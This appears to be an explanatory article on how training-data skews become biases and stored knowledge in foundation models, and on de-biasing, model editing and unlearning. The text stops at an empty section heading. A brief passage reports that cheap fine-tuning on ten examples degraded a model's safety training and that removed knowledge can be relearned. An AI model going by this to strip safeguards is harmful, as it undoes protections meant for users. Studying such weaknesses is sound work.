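# Using Training-Data Biases and Knowledge Storage to De-bias, Edit and Remove Knowledge from Foundation Models

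## What a model takes from its training data, and where one can intervene

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The best known are the large language models behind chat assistants, but there are also foundation models for images, speech and proteins. Almost all of a model's knowledge comes from its pretraining corpus, the text or other data from which it first learns, and is stored as numbers in the model's weights. The model learns facts this way, but also stereotypes, outdated information and sometimes instructions for doing harm. Researchers who want to change the unwanted part can study which patterns in the corpus produce which behaviour, or study where in the weights a piece of knowledge is stored and whether they can alter it there.

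### Learning by predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", which an illustrative model continues with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. To produce text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

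Pretraining sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers in the network. The training program feeds in real text and, at every position, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log p(true next token)

If the true word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. The program averages the loss over many positions and computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if a given parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

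Jurafsky and Martin list sentences whose endings a model might learn to predict: "The square root of 4 is" teaches a little arithmetic, and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" teaches a fact about Virginia Woolf. "The professor said that", if "he" follows often enough, teaches an association between professors and men. None of these examples is labeled as arithmetic, fact or stereotype, and gradient descent makes the same adjustment in each case, raising the probability of the token that followed. So there is no reason to expect stereotypes to be stored in a separate part of the weights, where one could find and remove them.

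### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, which stack about 12 to 96 or more blocks with the same structure. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" to show what these blocks do. GPT, an OpenAI language model, reliably continues the prompt with "Seattle".

A program first splits the prompt into tokens and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers. From then on each position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream, which passes upward through the blocks. Every block adds two things to it:

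h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l−1) is the previous block's output vector, a(l) is the contribution of the current block's attention layer, and m(l) is the contribution of its MLP layer.

In these models, attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse. At the final word, "of", the attention layer computes a query vector, and for that position and each earlier one it computes a key vector and a value vector. To measure how well each key matches the query, the layer takes their dot product, then scales and normalises the results into weights that sum to one. The higher a position's weight, the more its value vector contributes to the result at "of", so the last position can draw on "Needle", six words back.

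The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that lengthens it (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), sets negative entries to zero or applies a similar function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original length. Some designs use more than two matrices. Researchers who study stored facts treat this layer as a kind of look-up memory, and they reuse the attention terms "key" and "value" for the vectors that enter and leave its output matrix.

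After the last block, another matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and "Seattle" gets the highest. The model computes this answer by multiplying by matrices, rather than looking up an entry for the Space Needle. Changing a fact in a model is harder than changing it in a database because the same matrices are used for every other prompt.

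### From pretraining to release

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work with GPT, in which the model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded only with another request, to explain the theory of gravity. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train it first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses where one is better than the other, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

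The two phases differ greatly in size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report the budget for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training on 1,024 GPUs took about 56 days, roughly 47 for the base model and nine for post-training. The first stage of base-model training alone used some 5.5 trillion tokens. At $2 per GPU-hour, the full run would cost $2.75 million, for a model with less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters. Cleaning the corpus and retraining from scratch could in principle fix any defect, but Lizzo and Heck (2026), in the survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge this infeasible in most cases, and it would be absurd to do so for a single wrong fact.

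Who can try to repair a model depends on what its developer releases. Outsiders can send prompts to a closed model through a website or programming interface, but they cannot access its weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run and retrain the models, but they often do not publish the corpus. Developers of fully open models, a smaller group that includes Olmo 3, also release the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Much of the research that connects a model's behaviour to its corpus requires fully open models.

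### Two meanings of "bias"

A data skew is an uneven pattern in the corpus. It can concern groups. Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and other developed countries produce a disproportionate share of training text. It can also concern periods. A corpus ends on some date, so it will hold far more pages about a long-serving minister than about a successor who took office a month before that date. In image data, skew often concerns topics. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) describes how the builders of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, collected at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each of 500,000 visual concepts to keep common concepts from dominating the data. Many concepts still fell short of 20,000, and image generators that rely on CLIP fail to draw rare ones. Chen and colleagues call all such defects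 "biases", along with duplicated and mislabelled samples.

A social bias is a model's systematic preference for stereotyped over non-stereotyped statements about a group. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separately measure word associations in the corpus and bias in the model. For the corpus, they calculate how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. For the model, they compare the probabilities of paired sentences, such as one that describes Italy as full of lazy people and another that replaces "lazy" with "diligent". A bias score above 0.5 means the model favours the stereotyped version more often than not.

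A skew in the training data does not always produce a social bias. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on medical questions fell by 18 percent when the questions were not in English, which is a serious failure but not a stereotype. Evening out one count in the corpus may not remove a social bias, because the model may have learned the same association from other words.

Post-training does not seem to remove social bias either. Yahia and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that a preference for stereotyped sentences remained after post-training. For sentences about professions, the preference rose by 14.1 percent in OLMo 2 and 9.7 percent in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9 percent in Llama 3.2. For sentences about race, it fell slightly in all three. These figures come from sentence probabilities,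 so an assistant's actual replies could look less biased than the figures suggest.

### Three defects that need different repairs

Suppose an assistant has three faults. It assigns "she" a far higher probability than "he" after "The nurse said that". It names a former prime minister when asked who leads a certain country. And it can guide a user through a hazardous laboratory procedure, such as producing a dangerous pathogen.

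A model can learn to associate "nurse" with "she" even if every sentence in its training data is true, and "she" is often the right word. De-biasing has to weaken this association, and someone has to decide by how much. The target could be equal odds for "he" and "she" or the real proportions in the profession, and choosing between them is not a technical decision. If the text has already identified the nurse as a man or a woman, the model must still use the matching pronoun.

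An outdated prime minister's name is simpler to correct, because there is a right answer. Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle) or (this country, has as prime minister, the old name), and the edit replaces the object. This needs some care, because the old name is still the correct answer to a question about an earlier year. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example of outdated knowledge, in which a doctor's AI assistant recommends a drug that went out of use three years before.

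A triple cannot capture the laboratory procedure, which consists of facts, techniques and remedies for steps that go wrong. Many of the documents that contain it are ordinary biology texts. There is also nothing to put in its place. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes model editing, which works towards an answer fixed in advance, from unlearning, which removes information without necessarily supplying a substitute.

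Researchers assemble a forget set, the data whose knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, the data whose knowledge it should keep. In the formal definition, these two sets divide the whole training corpus, and the ideal result is the model that would have come from training on the retain set alone. Hardly anyone can build that ideal model for comparison when working with large language models, so Qiu and colleagues state a looser goal, that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should preserve everything else. When the target is as broad as a capability, the forget set is a sample. Researchers train against a collection of texts related to the capability and hope that the model loses the rest of the capability too.

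A repair that suits one fault can make another worse. Replacing "she" with "he" after every mention of a nurse would create the opposite bias, and deleting the old prime minister's name without adding the new one would leave the model without an answer when asked who the prime minister is.

### Where to intervene

Developers can intervene earliest by changing the data before training. They can leave documents out, add counterexamples or change the proportions of the mixture, so that the model never learns the unwanted pattern or learns a weaker one. This requires access to the corpus and the money for a training run.

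During training, developers can try to control where a model stores knowledge. With gradient routing, they let chosen data update only chosen parameters, which they can later delete. SISA is an older, cruder scheme with a similar aim. As Lizzo and Heck describe it, SISA splits the dataset into shards, trains a sub-model on each and combines the results. To remove a document, developers retrain only the sub-models trained on it. This saved a good deal of time on image classification and tabular data, but it requires a special training pipeline and much more storage, and Lizzo and Heck consider it rarely practical for today's language models.

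A developer can also change the finished weights. Model editing rewrites them to change a chosen fact, and unlearning adjusts them, usually by further training, to remove what the forget set represents. Both take much less compute than pretraining, and both can work on a model whose training corpus is secret. A developer can instead screen prompts and answers, but then the knowledge stays in the model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the screen.

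Researchers disagree about how much to expect from late repairs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field treats models too much as fixed objects and should study the training process, so that developers can step in when it goes wrong. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective de-biasing has to happen in pretraining. Their results only partly support this. Post-training left social bias largely in place, but so did changing the corpus, since 25 models that differed only in their data recipes had broadly similar bias profiles. None of those recipes was designed to reduce bias, so a better-targeted one might do more. But being able to change the corpus helps little unless developers know what to change.

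### Four tests

An intervention at any of these points first has to change the model's answer to the original prompt as intended. It also has to generalise to rewordings. If an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris in one sentence, but a question about where to go to visit it still brings up Seattle, the edit has changed little more than the response to one string of words. Meng and colleagues test for this in one of their evaluations, which uses 10,000 records, each with a factual statement, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact.

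Testing the unrelated fact shows whether the intervention leaves the rest of the model's knowledge intact, a property called locality or specificity. Gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method, shows why this test matters. It reverses the sign of the training loss, so each step lowers the probability of the forget set. In the experiments of *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), gradient ascent erased the target knowledge, but the model's perplexity rose above 1,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 1,000 is equivalent to guessing among a thousand equally likely tokens at every step. Such a model no longer gives out hazardous instructions because it can barely produce language.

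Finally, the change has to last, even though developers often keep training a model after editing it. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that further training erases edited facts much more easily than facts from pretraining, but that freezing the edited layers considerably reduced the loss. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that further training damaged edits even when the new data was unrelated to them. Training all the weights did more damage than LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices.

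A relearning test checks whether a removal lasts by measuring how much of the removed knowledge comes back with further training. With an open-weight model, the person doing that training may be trying to recover exactly what the developer removed, and may need very little data or money to do it. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, degraded a model's safety training.

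## How skews in the corpus become biases in the model

Training raises the probability of whatever token came next, so a model's probabilities drift towards the proportions in its corpus. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) gave the standard account of this idea in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They studied word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from which words occur near which others. The vectors contained human-like associations that nobody had deliberately put there, because the ordinary text used to compute them contains those associations.

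### Measuring an association in text

Raw counts are a poor measure of association, since common words turn up next to almost everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

A PMI of 0 means that the words are independent. With a base-2 logarithm, a PMI of 1 means that they occur together twice as often as they would by chance, and a PMI of −1 means half as often.

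Take an invented corpus of 1,000 sentences, each with one occupation and one pronoun:

| | she | he | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| engineer | 140 | 660 | 800 |
| total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

"She" occurs almost as often with "engineer" as with "nurse" only because "engineer" appears in four times as many sentences. "Nurse" appears in 20% of the sentences and "she" in 30%, so they would appear together in 6% by chance. They actually do so in 16%, which gives a PMI of log₂(0.16/0.06), or about 1.42. For "engineer" and "she", the PMI is −0.78. With "he", it is −1.81 for "nurse" and 0.24 for "engineer".

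A model that had to predict the pronoun from the occupation alone would minimize its average loss by copying the proportions in each row. It would give "she" a probability of 0.8 after "nurse" and 0.175 after "engineer". Unlike PMI, these probabilities don't correct for "he" being more common overall. A corpus can therefore be skewed both in how often women appear and in which occupations they appear with. Later training can change one of these skews in the model without changing the other.

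### Scoring stereotypes in a model

Two benchmarks supply most of the figures on social bias in language models. CrowS-Pairs consists of sentence pairs, one stereotyped and one not, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. An evaluation program computes the log-probability of each sentence, divides it by the sentence's length in bytes, and counts the pairs in which the stereotyped sentence comes out ahead:

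bias score = share of pairs with log P(stereotyped)/bytes > log P(anti-stereotyped)/bytes

On this scale, 50% counts as neutral. StereoSet works the same way but adds a nonsensical third sentence. For example, one item describes a chess player as Asian, Hispanic or "fox". A separate score measures how often the model ranks the meaningful sentences above the nonsensical one, which helps identify models that look unbiased only because they cannot process the text.

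*Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) reports what looks like such a case. Zhou and Lu translated 1,042 CrowS-Pairs items into four languages and measured the average gap between the paired sentences, where zero means no bias. Qwen 2.5 scored 26.4 in Chinese and 13.0 in Thai. They write that the model lacks proper support for Thai, and they attribute the low score to poor comprehension. They also point out that CrowS-Pairs comes from an American setting, and translation cannot add the stereotypes that Thai speakers hold.

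The 50% line is also an imperfect neutral point, because an untrained model can score well below it. Yahia and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B before training, when its weights were random and it could not have learned any stereotypes. It scored 46% on CrowS-Pairs overall and 21% on the religion pairs. By the end of pretraining, its religion score had risen to 43%. Measured against 50%, the trained model leans slightly away from religious stereotypes, even though training moved it 22 points towards them.

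The score also counts a pair the same whether the model slightly or overwhelmingly prefers the stereotype, and strong preferences in opposite directions can average out to 50%, the score that indicates no bias. Multiple-choice tests measure answers more directly, but they work badly on half-trained models. On BBQ, one such test, OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly preferred particular answer letters, which may have pulled their bias scores towards zero even while the sentence-pair benchmarks detected bias.

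### Bias appears early

Yahia and colleagues tracked bias across more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They define the acquisition of bias as the period when the bias score rises most sharply. For OLMo 2 1B, this was the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining, during which its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% to 58.1%. Much of that rise came by step 10,000, about half a percent of the way through pretraining, when the score was already 54.9%. The score was 59.7% at the end of pretraining and is the same for the finished assistant.

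General language ability improved over the same period. Yahia and colleagues report correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 between the CrowS-Pairs score and performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. These correlations are weak evidence of a connection, because any two curves that climb quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly.

The comparison with the corpus is more informative. For each benchmark item, Yahia and colleagues took the PMI between the group and the stereotyped word and subtracted the PMI between the group and the alternative. For the Italian example, this is PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent). They counted two words as occurring together if one was within 40 words of the other in a sample of the model's own pretraining corpus. They then ranked the items by this difference and by the model's preference, removed the part of each ranking that word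 frequency and sentence length could predict, and correlated what was left.

There was no positive correlation at initialisation, but from step 2,000 onwards it was consistently significant on both benchmarks, in OLMo 2 1B and in Pythia 1B, a research model with a public corpus. For OLMo, step 2,000 is about a thousandth of the way through pretraining. Later training largely preserved the correlation, and causal tracing showed that post-training also left the locations that matter for bias mostly unchanged.

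The timing is consistent with models learning stereotypes as ordinary word statistics. But the evidence is still correlational, and a statistically significant correlation can be weak. Words that often occur together also share topics and neighbouring words, and the model could have learned the association from any of these. Testing whether co-occurrence itself is the cause would require changing how often "Italy" and "lazy" occur together, retraining the model and checking whether its preference changed.

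### Changing the seed and the recipe

If the corpus determines the bias, models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds should have similar biases. Yahia and colleagues checked this with ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Overall scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. Scores for physical appearance differed by as much as 19 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so 14 pairs account for the difference. The model that scored nearest 50% on CrowS-Pairs did not score nearest 50% on StereoSet, so training several models and keeping the one with the best score is not a dependable way to reduce bias.

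The comparison of the 25 data recipes is closer to a causal test, because the models all trained on 100 billion tokens and differed only in their data. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% and StereoSet scores from 59.4% to 63.7%. There was only one model per recipe, so small differences in score could be due to chance.

Three of the recipes mixed Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, and two others used one of these corpora alone. As the share of DCLM-Baseline rose from zero to 100% in steps of 25 points, the StereoSet score went from 61.0% to 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%. Yahia and colleagues describe this pattern as non-monotonic, but each score has a confidence interval of about two points either way and the intervals overlap, so the variation may be noise. Either way, a developer could not have predicted a mixture's score by averaging the scores of the two corpora.

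Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for the Falcon+CC corpus but lowered it by 1.9 points for DCLM-Baseline. The same filter raised the StereoSet scores for both corpora, by 2.0 and 1.0 points respectively. Removing text from Reddit moved gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but raised race scores on one and lowered them on the other.

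The recipe that stands out kept only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier for educational text ranked highest. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0%, and here the confidence intervals do not overlap. The StereoSet score fell by only two points. The choice of documents can therefore affect measured bias considerably, but an improvement on one benchmark is a poor predictor of improvement on the other.

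### Occupations, from Dolma to OLMo

These benchmarks rank ready-made sentences. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) instead compared what OLMo 7B writes with its pretraining corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%.

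They then generated more than three million texts with three versions of the model, using prompts that did not mention gender. For the base model, the share of women in each occupation correlated strongly with the share in Dolma, but was on average 8.5 percentage points lower. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies the skew. Sampling method and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variance, so the sampling method is not the main cause. Part of the amplification may come from the measurement, because Thaler and colleagues discarded generated texts that contained both male and female words, and keeping only single-gender texts can exaggerate the majority gender's share.

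Post-training reversed the shortfall of women. Their share was 10.5 points higher than in Dolma after supervised instruction tuning, and 27.1 points higher after further training on human-preference data. Women became more common in nearly every field, but "men's jobs" were still recognisable. In the preference-trained model, the increase was 52 points for the sciences but only 7 for installation and repair.

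Word counts in the tuning data offer no simple explanation for this. In the instruction data, 61% of the gendered associations were male, which is more balanced than Dolma, and Thaler and colleagues suggest that this balance raised the share of women. They also found a smaller gender imbalance in the preferred answers in the preference data than in the rejected ones (12.8% against 20.4%), so training may have pushed the model away from male-dominated answers. They did not test either explanation by retraining the model with different tuning data.

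In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 7B, a newer model from the same family, write stories about workers in 15 occupations from prompts that didn't state the workers' gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Yet female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the supervised tuning data, where most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly as men's jobs. Gadhia and colleagues judge the surplus of female words too small to account for the shift.

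In both studies, the base model continued an unfinished text while the tuned versions followed an instruction, so some of the increase from the base model to the first tuned version may come from the change in prompt. The later increases do not have this problem, since the tuned versions shared the same prompts. The results also fit with the stability that Yahia and colleagues found, because post-training can change how often a model writes about women while largely preserving how it ranks jobs by their association with women.

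### Swapping the instruction data

The experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separates the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning more directly. It tests for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. For instance, a model with a framing bias prefers a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one described as having a 10% mortality rate, though the two descriptions are equivalent. The score for each bias is the difference between a model's answers to a neutral prompt and its answers to one with a biasing element, such as an irrelevant figure of 74% before a question about how much to allocate.

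Itzhak and colleagues trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 biases in each resulting model. The biases should be similar across models tuned on the same dataset if the instruction data created them, and across models with the same pretrained base if pretraining did.

The pretrained base mattered more than the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues compared groupings of the models by silhouette score, which measures how much closer the members of a group are to each other than to the other group, and runs from −1 to 1. The score was 0.104 for groups based on pretrained base, 0.028 for groups based on instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. They tuned the models with LoRA and a small sample of Flan, which could have understated the influence of tuning, but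 the same pattern appeared in fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral from other developers.

This evidence is causal, because the experimenters assigned the instruction data themselves, but it is limited. A silhouette score of 0.104 still means the groups overlap heavily, and OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their corpora. The experiment shows that these biases arise mainly before instruction tuning, but it does not identify which documents a developer should change.

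### Facts that appear too rarely

Uneven coverage also affects which facts a model can recall. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. Human annotators, who could consult the relevant text, did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions were not simply harder.

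Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether having more relevant documents causes the higher accuracy. They chose questions with anywhere from few to many relevant documents, deleted all of those documents from a web corpus (about 30% of it), and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. This model was much less accurate than one trained on the full corpus on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Accuracy hardly changed on rare questions, which neither model could answer. Deleting all the documents about a fact therefore does remove knowledge of it. But the experiment only compared all of the documents with none, so the gradual rise in accuracy from 10 documents to 10,000 remains a correlation. Yahia and colleagues did not run even this kind of test for stereotypes. They varied whole corpora and filters, but never the sentences that link one group to one trait.

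*Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining data and tracked their probabilities. Knowledge built up through many small updates, which gradually decayed unless the fact came up again, so a fact that appears only a few times in trillions of tokens has a long time to fade between appearances.

Larger models need fewer repetitions. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references automatically. They fitted this formula to the accuracy of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1:

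quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data. Across 16 models from four families, the formula explained 60% of the variance. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters added about 0.22 to quality in the Llama family, while ten times as many works on a topic added about 0.08 across families. At those rates, a model has to be roughly ten times larger to do equally well on a topic a thousand times rarer.

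Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it has separate directions in its internal space, so the facts interfere with one another. In this account, repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. Their data fit the account but do not prove it, because S comes from a catalogue of publications and is only a proxy for frequency in the training data, and they did not change the training data itself. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) likewise finds that scaling has improved average performance while failures on rare knowledge persist.

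A model's accuracy also depends on which name a question uses for an entity. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often an entity appears in the corpus from how often a particular form of its name does. Both correlate with accuracy in Pythia-12B, but the entity's overall frequency correlates more strongly. Searching only for exact strings therefore miscounts how much of the training text is about an entity. *LMEnt* (2025) instead counts mentions of the entity itself, which gives more accurate estimates of how often a fact appears.

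Frequency still matters when developers try to update a model by training it on new documents. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that how often an entity had appeared in pretraining was the strongest predictor of whether a model acquired or kept updated facts about it. Models picked up new facts about common entities for a few passes through the data and then lost them. They learned little or nothing about rare entities, so the gaps left by the original corpus were also the hardest to fill later.

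## De-biasing by changing the training data

If a corpus pairs "nurse" with "she" four times out of five, a developer can add sentences that pair "nurse" with "he", or rewrite, delete or give more weight to some of the existing sentences. All four methods rely on the assumption that the skew in the corpus causes the bias in the model, so using any of them also tests that assumption.

### Swapping group terms

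In counterfactual data augmentation, a program copies each sentence that contains a gendered term and swaps the term in the copy for its counterpart. For example, it keeps "The nurse said that she was tired" and adds "The nurse said that he was tired". A corpus with 200 nurse sentences and 800 engineer sentences would end up with 200 of each pronoun for "nurse" and 800 of each for "engineer". Every PMI between a job and a pronoun would then be zero, and a model that copied the proportions would give "she" and "he" equal odds after either job. The method therefore sets the target at equal odds, whatever the real proportions in the profession are.

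Swapping gendered words one at a time soon produces errors. "The nurse called her husband because she was about to give birth" becomes "The nurse called his wife because he was about to give birth", which is grammatical but absurd. "Her" can correspond to "his" or "him", so a program that always picks "his" turns "The doctor thanked her" into "The doctor thanked his". Swapping pronouns but not names produces sentences like "Virginia Woolf finished his novel", which make it harder for the model to learn which pronouns go with which names. In languages with gendered articles and adjectives, the program also has to change the ones that agree with a swapped noun.

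A language model can write cleaner sentence pairs. In *Bridging the Fairness Gap*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing a gendered word and a neutral one such as "boss", then swap the gendered word and correct the pronouns. They fine-tuned BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, on the pairs. BERT's score fell from 60.28 to 55.34 on StereoSet and from 57.25 to 50.43 on CrowS-Pairs, where 50 counts as neutral on both. RoBERTa, a similar model, started at 53.65 on StereoSet and barely changed. The fine-tuning ran on one consumer graphics card. But they also used a training loss that pulls male and female words to the same distance from the neutral ones, so the result does not show what balanced sentences would do alone.

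### Swapping pronouns late in pretraining

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, tested how pronouns in the pretraining data affect bias. They took four Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) from an earlier checkpoint. The models saw the same data in the same order, except that feminine pronouns replaced the masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21%. Since nothing else differed, any change in bias beyond random variation must come from the pronouns.

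The swap reduced stereotyped answers at every model size on WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype. The largest model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. CrowS-Pairs gender scores also fell, most clearly in the larger models, and the models lost little general language ability.

The swap went only one way, so the augmentation was not balanced. In the altered text, nurses and engineers alike are "she", so the pronouns don't distinguish men's jobs from women's. A model that always answered "she" would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of men's and women's jobs, even if it still associated engineering with men more than it did nursing. Some of the improvement may be a general shift toward "she". That does not obviously explain why the largest model went past the neutral point, and Biderman and colleagues suggest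 that bigger models learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns.

Repeating the end of a training run costs far less than starting again. Base training for Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, took 47 days. Based on that model's budget, repeating the last 7% would take a little over three days and cost about $160,000.

### Cheap trials on small models

Most researchers don't have the compute to do even that for every idea. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) proposes trying ideas first on BabyLMs, small models trained on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, speech to children and similar text. Pretraining a BERT-style model takes more than 500 GPU-hours, while the paper's BabyLM takes about 30.

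They first checked that the small model responds to de-biasing as BERT does. They applied several existing methods to both models, compared the resulting changes in bias and language ability, and found a correlation of 0.98. This figure overstates the similarity because it comes from only a few methods and is a canonical correlation, which weights the two changes to maximize the agreement between the models.

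In the pretraining experiments, Trhlik and colleagues measured bias as the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores. Counterfactual augmentation enlarged the corpus by about 59%. The model trained on this corpus learned some grammar more slowly but nearly caught up, and its bias did not grow the way it had in the ordinary run. Four random seeds gave similar curves.

A comparison run makes this result more convincing. Among 16 standard models, those with better language ability also tended to be more biased, so a treatment that only damages a model can look like de-biasing. To test for this, Trhlik and colleagues trained another model on a corpus with an equal number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences. Its language ability fell just as much, but its bias fell only slightly, so the swapped terms, not the repetition, caused most of the de-biased model's drop in bias.

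They ran a similar test on toxic text. Deleting the 3.39% of sentences that a classifier had flagged as toxic or hateful clearly reduced bias, but deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not. When Llama 3.3 70B instead rewrote the toxic sentences in inoffensive language, bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced Llama's own biases into the corpus. It also preserved the meaning of each sentence, so stereotypes could remain in politer wording.

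The best results came from perturbation augmentation, in which a language model rewrites sentences, randomly changing their references to gender and race. It reduced bias more than counterfactual augmentation and slightly improved language ability. The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment on RoBERTa that used about 800 times as much computing.

These trials are useful for ruling out bad ideas, but they use models that fill in masked words, and Trhlik and colleagues say that promising methods still need testing on larger models. Mistakes would be expensive on larger models. If augmentation lengthened Olmo 3's base training by the same 59%, it would add about 28 days and $1.4 million.

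### Reweighting and worst-case training

A developer can also leave the text alone and change how much each sentence counts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a chosen weight, often a larger one for rarer groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group the model currently predicts worst:

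minimise over θ: max over groups g of [average loss on group g]

θ stands for the model's parameters. Suppose a corpus has 900 sentences about Christians, with an average loss of 1, and 100 about Muslims, with an average loss of 3. The ordinary average is 1.2, which mostly reflects the larger group. Weighting the groups equally raises the average to 2. Group DRO reduces the loss on the sentences about Muslims until another group has a higher loss.

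All this equalises how well the model predicts text about each group, but it doesn't necessarily remove stereotypes. If most of the sentences about Muslims are hostile, a model can reach a low loss on them by learning the hostility.

*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) groups its training sentences by kind of bias (gender, race or religion). The sentences come from templates, and the main experiment uses 157,076 of them. BERT scored 59.15 on StereoSet after ordinary fine-tuning on this text and 59.75 with Group DRO, which is no better. Gandhi and colleagues' own method brought the score down to 52.25. The method trains a small extra network to sort the sentences into groups, gives rarer kinds of bias more weight, and then trains BERT on the largest losses in each group.

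The poor result for Group DRO may not be a fair test of the method. Gandhi and colleagues' formula multiplies each group's average loss by the group's share of the batch. These add up to the ordinary average loss, so the method should perform about as well as ordinary training, yet it lowered RoBERTa's score from 65.13 to 58.61. Either the code differs from the formula or scores vary a good deal between runs, and we can't tell which from one run per method.

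### Finding the documents behind a behaviour

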